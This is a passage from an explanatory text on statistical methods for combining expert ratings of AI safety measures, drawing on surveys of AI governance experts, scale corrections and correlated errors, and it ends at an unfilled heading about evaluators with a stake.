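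In the 1980s Peyton Young, an economist and mathematician, showed when this is the best estimate. He used Condorcet's model with a probability p above one half that any evaluator orders a pair correctly, and with errors that are independent between evaluators and between pairs. If an order agrees with a of the comparisons and conflicts with d of them, the likelihood of the comparisons is proportional to:

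pᵃ × (1 − p)ᵈ

Since a and d always add up to the same total, the likelihood is highest for the order with the lowest d, which is the order the Kemeny rule picks. If p is 0.6, the order with 8 conflicts is (0.6 ÷ 0.4)², or 2.25, times as likely as one with 10.

The most likely order doesn't always begin with the measure most likely to be best. In the example with X, Y and Z, the Kemeny order is X, Y, Z, with 4 conflicts out of 15. But a measure's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of the two orders that put it first. If all six possible orders are equally plausible beforehand and p is 0.55, Y has a 44% chance of being the best measure and X has a 40% chance. X becomes the better choice only when p exceeds about 0.59. Young found more generally that when evaluators are barely better than chance, the Borda winner is the best guess for the top measure.

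Both situations are realistic for expert panels. If the measures' values and the noise in the ratings are normally distributed, an evaluator whose ratings have a reliability of 0.2 orders a random pair of measures correctly about 65% of the time. With the reliability of 0.08 that Forscher and colleagues found for grant reviewers, this drops to about 59%.

Condorcet's model is a strong simplification. Evaluators are more likely to be right about a pair when one measure is clearly better, and their errors may be shared. If the ratings express different values rather than errors about a fact, there is no true order to estimate, and Young's argument gives no reason to prefer the Kemeny rule. One could still defend the rule as a compromise that overrules as few individual comparisons as possible.

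### A survey in which almost everything won

Another problem in real surveys of AI experts is that many measures get nearly the highest possible score. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on what "AGI labs", including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of 92 invited experts from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere responded. They rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree that labs should do this) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know".

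On average, 85.2% of the experts somewhat or strongly agreed with a practice, and the mean score was 1.39. They disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. They agreed least that labs should notify other labs before releasing powerful models, but the mean score for this practice was still positive, at 0.44.

The results barely separate the leading practices. Seven of them tie at 98% agreement, because 50 of the 51 experts agreed with each:

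- pre-deployment risk assessments
- evaluations for dangerous capabilities
- third-party model audits
- safety restrictions on how people can use a model
- red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model behave dangerously
- monitoring of deployed systems
- internal review of research before publication

The median is even less useful, since 33 of the 50 practices tie at the highest possible median of 2. The mean ranks risk assessments first at 1.90 and dangerous-capability evaluations second at 1.88. But each of these means has a standard error of 0.05, so the 0.02 gap could easily be due to chance.

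Some differences in mean rating are due to a single expert. Safety restrictions (mean 1.80) and red teaming (mean 1.76) both received 42 answers of "strongly agree" and 8 of "somewhat agree". Their means differ only because the remaining expert was neutral about safety restrictions but strongly disagreed with red teaming.

Other practices also change rank depending on the rule. Monitoring deployed systems and using state-of-the-art alignment techniques, which aim to make a model behave as intended, have exactly the same mean. Monitoring ranks higher on total agreement (98.0% to 96.1%), while alignment techniques rank higher on the share of experts who strongly agreed (82.4% to 78.4%). A rule that picks the practice with the highest worst rating would put dangerous-capability evaluations ahead of all 49 others, because nobody who gave an opinion on them chose anything below "somewhat agree".

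The wording of the survey probably contributed to the ties. Schuett and colleagues suspect that experts agreed so often because the statements were abstract and did not specify how labs should carry out each practice. They regard the high agreement as useful, since they aimed to find practices with broad support that others could then work out in detail. In the summary *New Survey*, the audit statement reads "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", with nothing about who would pay for the audits or what the auditors could see. The experts also did not have to choose between practices, so someone could strongly agree with 30 of them without indicating which should come first.

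The top of this list therefore gives little guidance to a regulator who can add only one requirement. Red teaming, which has the fifth-highest mean, is only 0.14 points behind the leading practice. The survey is more informative about the bottom of the list, where the fifth-lowest practice is 0.46 points above the lowest.

### What happens to "don't know" answers

An analyst who reports percentages also has to decide whether to count people who have no opinion. Schuett and colleagues used both of the usual approaches, keeping "I don't know" answers in the total for percentages and leaving them out for means. The table below compares the two approaches for three practices. The last column is recalculated from their published counts.

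| Practice | Agree | Don't know | All answers | Agreement among all answers | Agreement without "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting researchers from other labs examine a model | 23 | 7 | 39 | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Enterprise risk management | 29 | 13 | 51 | 56.9% | 76.3% |
| Avoiding sudden jumps in capability | 21 | 4 | 37 | 56.8% | 63.6% |

Enterprise risk management, a company-wide framework for handling risks, ranks second of the three if the total includes "don't know" answers and first if it excludes them. Including them effectively treats them as a failure to agree. That is misleading here, because Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know what enterprise risk management was, and say they should have described it more clearly.

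Leaving out "don't know" answers can also mislead. A measure that only three specialists understand would score 100% agreement if all three liked it. It is therefore best to report the number of "don't know" answers next to the percentage. Even one can affect the top of the list. Agreement with dangerous-capability evaluations rises from 50 out of 51 to 50 out of 50 when its one "don't know" answer is removed, which breaks the seven-way tie.

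The number of answers also varies because 20 of the 50 statements were optional, and only 36 to 39 people responded to each of these. The group of raters therefore differed somewhat between practices, and an unusually generous or strict group could move a practice up or down.

Some surveys also let experts answer that a measure is not feasible, which is not the same as having no opinion. Imagine 20 experts, of whom 12 agree that a measure would be effective, 2 disagree, 4 don't know and 2 call it infeasible. The measure's agreement is:

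- 60% among all 20 experts
- 75% among the 16 who expressed a view of any kind
- 86% among the 14 who judged its effectiveness

The last figure indicates whether the measure would work if someone managed to carry it out. The two experts who consider it infeasible have given a reason not to require it next year, so leaving them out of that decision makes the measure look better than it is. An expert might also believe that a measure is infeasible but highly effective in principle, so asking about feasibility and effectiveness separately would be clearer than asking one question with an extra option.

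### Agreement compared with a list of the ten best

Uuk and colleagues reduced the problem of ties by asking experts for two kinds of answer. Experts stated whether they agreed that each of 27 measures would be effective against each of four kinds of risk. They also chose the ten measures they considered best, so even an expert who agreed that all 27 would be effective had to leave out 17.

Three measures did well on both: third-party audits before a model's release, pre-deployment risk assessments, and a measure that combined safety incident reports with the sharing of security information. Each had the agreement of more than 60% of experts for all four kinds of risk, and more than 40% included it among their ten. The 40% threshold is only slightly above chance, since each measure would appear on about 37% of the lists if every expert chose exactly ten of the 27 measures at random.

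Among the other measures, prohibiting high-stakes applications of AI ranked higher on the lists of ten than on agreement, while giving vetted researchers access to models ranked lower. One explanation is that the two questions measure different kinds of support. A ban may divide experts but seem essential to its supporters, like measure A, which evaluators 1 and 2 rated 10. Researcher access may resemble measure C, which most evaluators rated as good but nobody ranked first. Experts may also have left a measure off their list because another one on it did the same job.

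Uuk and colleagues warn that experts may simply have answered inconsistently. The two types of answer alone can't settle this. A researcher could look for experts who disagreed that a measure was effective but then included it in their ten, since priorities can't easily explain such answers. Asking the same experts again a few weeks later would show how much their lists change for no reason. Until someone runs these checks, the shifts are weak evidence that experts see bans as a priority.

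Audits and risk assessments are near the top of both surveys, and reporting incidents has 96.1% agreement in Schuett and colleagues' survey. A regulator can't use either survey to choose between audits and incident reporting, because both measures did very well in both. The questions also differed, since Schuett and colleagues asked what labs should do and Uuk and colleagues asked what would be effective.

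### Newer surveys

Both surveys record the opinions of particular experts in 2023 and 2024. AI systems and the laws that apply to them have changed since, and the same people might answer differently today.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements on the same scale from −2 to 2. The statements concerned thresholds, the points at which an AI system would require additional safeguards. The statements' mean scores ranged from 1.56, for the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, to −1.43, for the statement that AI companies alone should set them.

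This range is much wider than in the 2023 survey, where every mean was positive. The main reason is probably that the list included rival proposals, such as having companies, governments or panels of stakeholders set the thresholds, and it is hard to agree with all of them. Even so, the five highest means are again close together, between 1.46 and 1.56. Some participants also dropped out, with about 160 people answering the first question and about 113 answering the last.

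The 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is newer and larger, with 272 experts, but it covers 24 risks from AI rather than measures against them. The experts gave each risk a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. A regulator could use these results to decide which harms deserve the most weight, but would still need evidence on which measures reduce them.

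### Fixing the rule in advance or reporting several

The main argument for fixing the rule before anyone sees the ratings is that it prevents analysts from choosing a rule because of the measure it favours. An analyst who likes measure C could report the share of ratings at 7 or above, and one who likes D could argue that safety requires attention to the worst rating. Both choices sound reasonable, and even an honest analyst may find the rule that supports a favourite measure more convincing without noticing the bias.

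To prevent this, an analyst has to commit to the details of the rule as well as its name. These include the cut-off or the amount of trimming, how to treat "don't know" answers and how to break ties. In the table with measures A to D, an analyst who had committed only to "the share of high ratings" could still make any of the four measures win by choosing the cut-off. Schuett and colleagues registered an analysis plan for their 2023 survey in advance and listed where they departed from it, so readers can see which decisions they made later.

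Agreeing on the rule early also forces the regulator to decide what it wants. The mean suits a regulator that cares about total expected benefit and trusts the evaluators to use the scale in a similar way. The median suits one that worries about extreme scores, and choosing the measure whose lowest rating is highest suits one that wants to avoid serious objections. Participants can discuss these priorities more calmly before they know which measure would win under each rule.

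But a single rule can hide how close the result is. If the regulator had committed to the mean, it would have reported audits as the winner among the four original measures without showing that most evaluators prefer incident reporting. A fixed rule may also be nearly useless, as the median would have been for a survey in which 33 practices share the top score. Reporting the results under several rules reveals both problems.

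When several rules give the same winner, the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In the table with measures A to D, B wins under four rules, but all four wins depend on the ratings from evaluators 3, 4 and 5. If one of those three had misjudged B badly enough, all four results could change. Counting the results as four votes for B and two for A would therefore be a mistake.

The regulator can combine the two approaches by committing to one rule for the decision and to reporting the results of a few others, whatever they show. If the winners differ, the regulator still follows the chosen rule, but it knows that the decision depends on that rule and can look more closely at the winning measures. Publishing the number of evaluators who gave each score lets others try rules that the regulator did not consider. Publishing full anonymised score sheets is better still, because pairwise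 majorities and the Borda count can't be calculated without knowing which scores came from the same person.

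## Evaluators who use the scale differently

Taking the mean assumes that a point means the same thing whoever gives it. But some evaluators are more severe than others, and some keep all their scores between 5 and 7 while others range from 0 to 10. The steps between labels may also be unequal. For example, moving from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" may take a bigger change of mind than moving from "neutral" to "somewhat agree".

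Analysts can choose between several scale corrections. Corrections that allow for more kinds of difference between evaluators require analysts to estimate more about each evaluator, which takes more ratings.

### Subtracting each evaluator's mean

The simplest correction is to subtract each evaluator's average from their scores. In the first section's table, evaluator 3 averages 7.5, so their 9 for audits becomes +1.5. Evaluator 4 averages 4.5, so their 5 for audits becomes +0.5.

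If everyone rates every measure, the correction leaves the order of the means unchanged, but it can change the winner under other rules. In that table, audits and incident reporting tie with a median of 7, but after the correction incident reporting has the higher median, 1.25 to 0.5.

The correction also discards how high or low each evaluator's scores were overall. An evaluator who gives every measure a 2 and one who gives every measure a 9 both end up with a row of zeros. A regulator who wants to know whether any measure is worth adopting still needs the original scores.

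### Dividing by each evaluator's spread

*Standardising* goes one step further and divides the result by the standard deviation of the evaluator's scores, so that everyone has the same spread. In the invented table with measures A to D, the standard deviations are 3.5 for evaluator 1, 2.6 for evaluator 2, 1.1 for evaluators 3 and 4, and 1.6 for evaluator 5. The standardised scores are:

| | A | B | C | D |
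|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 1.57 | −0.71 | −1.00 | 0.14 |
| Evaluator 2 | 1.45 | −1.26 | 0.29 | −0.48 |
| Evaluators 3 and 4 (each) | −0.45 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 |
| Evaluator 5 | −1.26 | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| Average of all five | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.73 |

A had the highest mean before standardising, but B now leads by 0.40 to 0.17. Evaluators 1 and 2 originally rated A above B by 8 and 7 points, a total of 15, while the other three rated B above A by a total of only 8. After standardising, the first two evaluators favour A by a total of 5.0, and the other three favour B by a total of 6.1.

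Standardising the ratings in the table of audits, incident reporting, filtering and whistleblower protection leaves audits in first place but moves whistleblower protection above filtering. The order changes because standardising reduces the influence of evaluator 5, who used the widest range and was the only one to prefer filtering.

### Habit or conviction

Whether B should win depends on why evaluators 1 and 2 spread their scores so widely. If they do this with any list, their 10s mean little more than other people's 8s, and standardising removes the extra influence this habit gave them. But they may have good reason to think that A would prevent far more harm than B. In that case the eight-point gap reflects their judgement of how much more, and standardising discards this information, which a regulator needs to compare benefits.

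If the ratings express values, whoever combines them has to decide how much weight strong feelings deserve. Standardising gives all evaluators about the same influence, however much they care. That seems fair to people who believe in equal votes, and it limits what someone can gain by exaggerating. Others would argue that a group should give way to members who have much more at stake.

Standardising can also make a weak preference look strong. If one evaluator scores four measures 5, 5, 5 and 6, and another scores them 0, 0, 0 and 10, both evaluators' last scores are standardised to 1.73. If an evaluator gives every measure the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the calculation fails.

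Four scores are too few to tell whether an evaluator habitually uses a wide range. If an evaluator's scores are normally distributed with a long-run standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of any four of them will usually fall between 0.5 and 3.1. The evaluator's scores for other lists of measures would help. The regulator could also ask every evaluator to score a few described examples, such as an audit regime that halves a certain risk. Someone who gives that example a 10 when the others give it a 7 is using the scale differently. If everyone scores the examples alike, the wide range for A to D probably reflects conviction.

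### When each evaluator rates only some measures

With a long list, each evaluator may have time for only part of it. A lenient evaluator then raises the averages of whichever measures they happened to rate. In the invented example below, evaluators F and G have only filtering in common:

| | Audits | Incident reporting | Output filtering | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator F | 7 | 6 | 4 | – |
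| Evaluator G | – | – | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Average after subtracting each evaluator's mean | 1.33 | 0.33 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| Value fitted by least squares | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Whistleblower protection ties for first place on the plain average, but only because it was assigned to G, who scored filtering four points higher than F did. Subtracting each evaluator's mean puts whistleblower protection above filtering, although G, the only person who rated both, preferred filtering. The correction fails because it treats each evaluator's set of measures as equally good on average, and F's set was better.

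*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) gives a realistic example, adapted from a university's internal competition for research funding. One assessor's scores averaged 61.0, while the whole panel averaged 66.9. Subtracting means would treat this assessor as severe. But comparisons with colleagues who had scored the same proposals suggested that the assessor was 8.7 points too lenient and had received weak proposals.

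The comparison with colleagues comes from fitting the values and the offsets together. The statistician R. A. Fisher developed this approach for crop trials, using the same model of value, offset and remaining error as in the section on noise. It chooses the values and offsets that minimise the sum, over all the ratings, of:

(rating − value of the measure − evaluator offset)²

Adding a point to every value and subtracting one from every offset would fit equally well, so the analyst also has to fix the level, for example by making the offsets add up to zero. In the table, F's offset is then −2 and G's is +2, which gives the values in the last row. If every evaluator rates every measure, each measure's fitted value is its average rating.

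The method works only if shared measures link all the evaluators, directly or through a chain of others. Suppose F and G had no measure in common. If G gave higher scores, the regulator could not calculate whether G was more lenient or had rated better measures. To prevent this, the regulator can have everyone rate one or two of the same measures, or have one person rate every measure. MacKay and colleagues tried their method on a postgraduate course where four lecturers each marked only some of the students, but the coordinator marked them all.

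### Why a few ratings give poor offsets

The difference between two evaluators can be estimated from a single link, but the estimate is unreliable. If G had given filtering a 6 instead of an 8, the estimated difference would fall from four points to two, and whistleblower protection would move from last place to third.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated a variance of 0.24 for the offsets at NeurIPS 2014 and 1.27 for the remaining error. Suppose a reviewer has scored four papers, and an analyst corrects one of those scores using the other three. Even if the analyst knew the true values of those three papers, the estimated offset would have an error variance of 1.27 ÷ 3, or 0.42. Subtracting it would add more error than it removed, because the offsets themselves have a variance of only 0.24. The correction starts to help only with six other ratings, when the error variance falls to 0.21.

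A more cautious analyst would subtract only part of the estimated offset. With these variances and three other ratings, the best share to subtract is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.42), or about 36%.

This may be why scale corrections have sometimes disappointed people who tried them. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, who experimented with normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". They point to problems with small samples and overly simple models of how people use a scale.

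### Evaluators who state their confidence

MacKay and colleagues extended Fisher's method to panels whose members also state how sure they are. An evaluator gives each score with a margin of uncertainty, chosen so that there is a two-thirds chance that the right score lies within it. The method then gives the rating a weight of:

1 ÷ (margin of uncertainty)²

A score of 70 ± 5 therefore counts four times as much as a score of 70 ± 10. The analyst multiplies each squared error in the least-squares sum by this weight and finds the values and offsets as before.

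In a simulated test of the method, 15 assessors scored 3,000 items on a scale of 0 to 100. With two assessors per item, plain averages had a mean error of about 10 points, and reducing it to 6 points took more than six assessors per item. Fisher's method reduced the error to 6 points with two or three assessors per item, and using the confidence ratings reduced it by about one more point.

The simulation was very favourable to scale correction. With two assessors per item, each assessor scored 400 items, which is plenty for estimating an offset. The offsets also varied as much as the items' true values, whereas in the NeurIPS data their variance was about a fifth as large. The simulated scores came from almost the same model that the method assumes, so the simulation did not test what happens when people use the scale in more complicated ways.

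The funding competition was a harder test. Eleven assessors graded 43 proposals, two to each proposal, and the university funded the ten with the highest plain averages. The assessors rated their confidence only as high, medium or low. MacKay and colleagues converted these ratings into weights that made a high-confidence score count about nine times as much as a low-confidence one. Fisher's method would have replaced four of the ten winners, and the confidence-weighted method five. Only four proposals were in the top ten under all three methods.

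The competition can't show which list was best, since nobody knows the true quality of the proposals. The two corrected methods fitted the scores more closely, but they also had more quantities to adjust. A comparison that penalised the extra quantities favoured plain averaging slightly, though different assumptions changed the result. Even under the corrected methods, only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. MacKay and colleagues conclude that the assessment needed a better design. *Two cultures* (2020), a later and more enthusiastic account of the work, claims that the method removes luck from panel assessments, but the work's own results don't support this.

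Confidence weights also give overconfident people more influence. An evaluator who states a margin half as wide as everyone else's gets four times the weight, whether or not that confidence is justified. MacKay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that stated confidence may also need correcting. They also list differences in range among the problems the method does not handle. For a regulator with five evaluators and four measures, stated confidence may be more useful for finding out who knows the subject than for calculating weights.

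### Unequal steps between labels

Researchers often turn survey labels into equally spaced numbers, as Schuett and colleagues did when they scored answers from −2 to 2. Suppose three of five experts strongly agree with measure X and two are neutral, while all five somewhat agree with measure Y. With 2 points for "strongly agree", 1 for "somewhat agree" and 0 for "neutral", X has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.0. But if "somewhat agree" is closer in meaning to "strongly agree" than to "neutral" and should get 1.5 points, Y has the higher average, 1.5 to 1.2. The survey answers alone don't show which spacing is right.

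*Ordinal models* avoid choosing the numbers in advance. They assume that each evaluator has an impression of a measure on a continuous scale and picks a label according to where that impression falls between a series of cut-offs. With five labels, each evaluator has four cut-offs, and the model can let these differ from person to person. The probability that an evaluator chooses a particular label is:

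P(impression is below the label's upper cut-off) − P(impression is below its lower cut-off)

Suppose a measure has a value of 1.2 on the continuous scale, and impressions of it vary around that value with a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator whose cut-off for "strongly agree" is 1 will choose that label 58% of the time. An evaluator whose cut-off is 2 will choose it only 21% of the time, although both see the measure the same way. A lenient evaluator has low cut-offs, and one who rarely uses the extremes has widely spaced cut-offs. Unequal gaps between cut-offs represent unequal steps between labels.

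This flexibility requires a lot of data. With five evaluators and four cut-offs each, there are 20 cut-offs to estimate, as many as the ratings the panel would give to four measures. On a scale from 0 to 10, there would be 50. Analysts can reduce the data needed by assuming that the evaluators' cut-offs are similar, but with a short list of measures that assumption would largely determine the answer. Ordinal models are better suited to a survey like that of Schuett and colleagues, in which 51 experts each rated at least 30 statements. For a small panel, describing each label in concrete terms before scoring starts is more practical.

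### Can anyone trust more than the rankings?

Many researchers have concluded that only the order of each evaluator's scores is reliable, because evaluators may use a scale in ways that no simple model captures. Wang and Shah challenged this view. They assumed that each evaluator sees a measure's true value but reports it through an unknown personal distortion, which can stretch or shift the scale in any way that still gives better measures higher scores.

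Their main example has two evaluators and two measures. Each evaluator scores a different measure, assigned at random. Nobody has compared the two measures, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than guess. Picking the measure with the higher score is not always better than guessing. If one evaluator is so lenient that all their scores exceed the other's, this method always picks the measure the lenient evaluator scored, which is the better one half the time.

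Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule beats guessing under every possible distortion, but that a partly random rule can. It picks the higher-scoring measure with a probability that grows with the gap between the two scores, for example:

probability = ½ × (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap))

Suppose that audits are in fact better than filtering. A lenient evaluator would give them 9 and 8, and a severe one would give them 3 and 1. There are two equally likely assignments:

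| Assignment | Score for audits | Score for filtering | Chance that the rule picks audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient evaluator scores audits | 9 | 1 | 94% |
| Severe evaluator scores audits | 3 | 8 | 8% |

Averaged over the two assignments, the rule picks audits 51.4% of the time. It beats guessing because the misleading gap of 5 is smaller than the correct gap of 8. The difference of 3 is the sum of the lenient evaluator's one-point preference for audits and the severe evaluator's two-point preference. This sum is positive whenever both evaluators score the better measure higher, so if one assignment is misleading, the other has a larger gap in the right direction, and the rule relies on it more heavily.

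The result also holds with noisy scores if the noise is added after the distortion and every error is drawn independently from the same distribution. That distribution can have any shape, and the analyst doesn't need to know it. But the condition fails if evaluators share an error about one measure, such as a tendency to overrate audits, or if ratings are more scattered for some measures than for others.

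Wang and Shah extended their argument to larger problems. When many evaluators each score one of two measures, a majority vote among repeated uses of their random rule always beats guessing, while the mean and the median don't always do so, however large the panel is. When evaluators each compare a random pair from a longer list, and all true orders are equally likely beforehand, a method that uses the scores is more likely to recover the full order than any method that uses only the rankings.

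These results show that scores can sometimes add useful information to rankings even when the analyst doesn't know how people distort the scale. They do not justify averaging raw scores, and the guaranteed advantage may be tiny, as in the example. Protecting against every distortion can also make a rule less accurate when evaluators use the scale correctly. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, simply comparing such evaluators' scores would have been right every time. A version of the random rule that gave the most protection when one evaluator was biased was wrong about 38% of the time on the same scores.

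A regulator would also struggle to justify choosing a safety requirement partly by lottery. When five evaluators rate all four measures, the rankings already contain a lot of information. The theory doesn't describe the table with measures A to D very well, because the evaluators in the table disagree about the order. A personal distortion that preserves the order can't explain why evaluator 1 prefers A and evaluator 3 prefers B. That disagreement must come from noise, knowledge or values, and no scale correction can resolve it. The rankings are useful as a check. If a measure wins on raw scores but loses on standardised scores and on rankings, as A does, its win depends on how a few people used the scale.

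### Panel grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent example of panel grading, though it grades AI companies rather than safety measures. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain they reviewed, but not every expert reviewed every domain.

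The grading sheets defined the grades by absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. This should make the reviewers use the scale more similarly, but they could still decide how much each piece of evidence mattered. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which concerns companies' published safety policies, divides the task more finely. It has seven criteria, each graded separately, and 21 indicators that make them concrete. Narrower questions leave less room for differences in emphasis, though reviewers can still be severe or lenient on each one.

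The Future of Life Institute converts the grades to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A− and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. The published method does not mention any correction for severity.

If the same reviewers graded all nine companies in a domain, their offsets cannot affect the companies' order in that domain, but the offsets do affect comparisons between domains. The institute reports that existential safety, which concerns preparation for extreme risks from future AI, is the industry's weakest domain. The companies may well be worst in this domain, but the experts who graded it may also have been harsher than those who graded the others.

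A reviewer's severity can also change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed to keep it at a C+. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer grading a step higher throughout, such as giving a B− instead of a C+, would have raised the score by at least 0.04 and preserved the C+. One reviewer was new in this edition, and the institute had added two indicators, so small changes since the last edition are weak evidence that a company's practices changed.

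The conversion also makes the steps unequal. On the usual American scale a D− is worth 0.7, so the step from F to D− is about twice as large as most others, which matters in an index with many Fs. The institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but it prevents outsiders from estimating offsets or trying another conversion. Publishing each reviewer's average grade by domain, without names, would let readers check whether some reviewers grade more severely than others, while revealing little about who graded which company harshly.

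## Errors and interests that evaluators share

Scale correction compares evaluators with one another, so it cannot reveal an error that all of them make. Suppose the five evaluators in the first section's table have all read the same overoptimistic report about audits and score audits a point too high as a result. Audits then average 7.0 instead of 6.0, which puts them ahead of incident reporting at 6.8. The extra point is a bias, so adding five more evaluators who had read the report would not remove it.

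A shared error that raises all four measures equally leaves their order unchanged but makes them look more worthwhile than they are.

### The effective number of evaluators

Most errors are partly shared. Let c be the correlation between two evaluators' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If every evaluator's errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the average of n evaluators has an error variance of:

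variance of one evaluator's error × (1 + (n − 1)c) ÷ n

With independent errors, the variance would simply be divided by n. The *effective number of evaluators* is the number of independent evaluators whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

When the correlation c is 0.5, ten evaluators are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ c, so no panel with this correlation can be equivalent to more than 2 independent evaluators.

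| Correlation between errors | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem for normally distributed errors and showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They described the upper limits as "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) credits them with a formula for how much another expert adds when their views correlate with those of the existing experts.

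Nobody can calculate c directly for AI safety measures, because that requires knowing their true values. The correlation between the evaluators' ratings is no substitute, since evaluators also agree when they are right. For the same reason, the reliability formulas in the section on noise can make a panel whose members all have the same blind spot look more reliable than a diverse one. A regulator therefore has to use the evaluators' backgrounds and sources to judge how much error they are likely to share.

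### Where shared errors come from

Evaluators often rely on the same evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines how a decision-maker should combine expert opinions that are dependent because the experts share information. If ten evaluators all base their views of audits on one case study, the regulator has ten interpretations of a single case. Asking each evaluator which evidence mattered most would reveal the overlap.

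People with the same training or employer may also share a *threat model*, a set of assumptions about who or what would cause harm and how. Evaluators who mainly worry about terrorists asking a chatbot for help will probably value output filtering, while those who mainly worry about a company hiding test results will probably prefer whistleblower protection. A panel recruited from one research group might agree on filtering only because its members all imagine the same kind of attack.

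The wording of a question can mislead every respondent. Uuk and colleagues told all 76 experts to assume good execution and oversight. If that assumption made a measure look better than it would be in practice, surveying more experts the same way would not have corrected the error. The assumption may have raised the ratings of audits more than those of most measures. Experts commented that auditors lack standardised evaluation methods and need independence and expertise, but a well-executed audit would already have solved these problems.

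Choosing which measures to rate can introduce an error that all the evaluators share. Uuk and colleagues started with 37 measures, had 15 attendees of an AI safety conference rate them, and used the results to refine the list to 27. If those attendees underrated a measure, the later experts may never have had a chance to rate it. The later experts could suggest other measures in their comments, but the other experts did not rate those suggestions.

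### Who responds to a survey

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts, and 76 responded. People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of the respondents. The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| Sector | Invited | Responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Non-profits | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
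| Other | 34 | 9 | 26% |

Uuk and colleagues suggest that the survey may therefore lack practical knowledge about carrying out the measures, and that academics and non-profit staff may have pushed the results towards theoretical or cautious views. They have little confidence in these explanations because the sample is small. The share of respondents living in the United States was also lower than planned, at 40.8% compared with 54.1% of those invited.

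A higher response rate would not have made the sample representative of all experts. The researchers built the invitation list partly from papers they considered influential, colleagues' recommendations and their own professional networks. These are sensible ways to find knowledgeable people, but people found this way tend to read and trust the same work.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues had a very different panel. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the survey, summarised in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (david_reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025). One reviewer worried that the sample overrepresented people who already favoured strict safety norms, and noted that over 40% of respondents were affiliated with AGI labs. The other pointed out that some statements came from the labs' own current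 or planned practices, so lab employees may have been endorsing what their employers already did.

Both surveys found strong support for third-party audits. One panel had many company employees and the other had few, so this agreement is better evidence than the same result from two similar panels. But the surveys are not independent. Noemi Dreksler worked on both, and Uuk and colleagues list the earlier survey as a source for their audit measure. The respondents may also have read much of the same material.

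### Reweighting by group

Analysts can partly correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. They calculate the average rating within each group, multiply it by the share of the sample that the group should make up, and add up the results.

Suppose the six industry respondents had given audits an average of 4 out of 10, and the other 70 had given them an average of 8. These scores are invented. The plain average would be 7.7. Restoring industry to its 17.2% share of the invitations would give:

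0.172 × 4 + 0.828 × 8 = 7.3

Each industry answer then counts about 2.4 times as much as any other, so the result depends heavily on six people. If one of them changed a score from 4 to 10, the weighted average would rise by 0.17 points, compared with 0.08 without weights. The calculation also assumes that these six think like the 46 industry experts who did not respond. That would be wrong if, for example, only supporters of regulation answered.

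Weighting cannot represent a group with no respondents, because there is no average to multiply. The same is true of smaller groups within a sector. If none of six industry respondents has built an output filter, giving all six more weight does not add that knowledge. The only solution is to recruit someone with the missing viewpoint. In surveys of AI experts, the missing group is often the public. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that stakeholder groups differ significantly in how they identify and rate risks.

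The analyst also has to decide each group's share. The 17.2% in the example is the industry share of an invitation list that the researchers wrote themselves. If the ratings express values, the shares should reflect who deserves a say. If the ratings estimate a fact, a group should get a larger share only when its members know something the others don't. Publishing each group's average separately avoids hiding this decision in a single number.

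### Evaluators with a stake in the result

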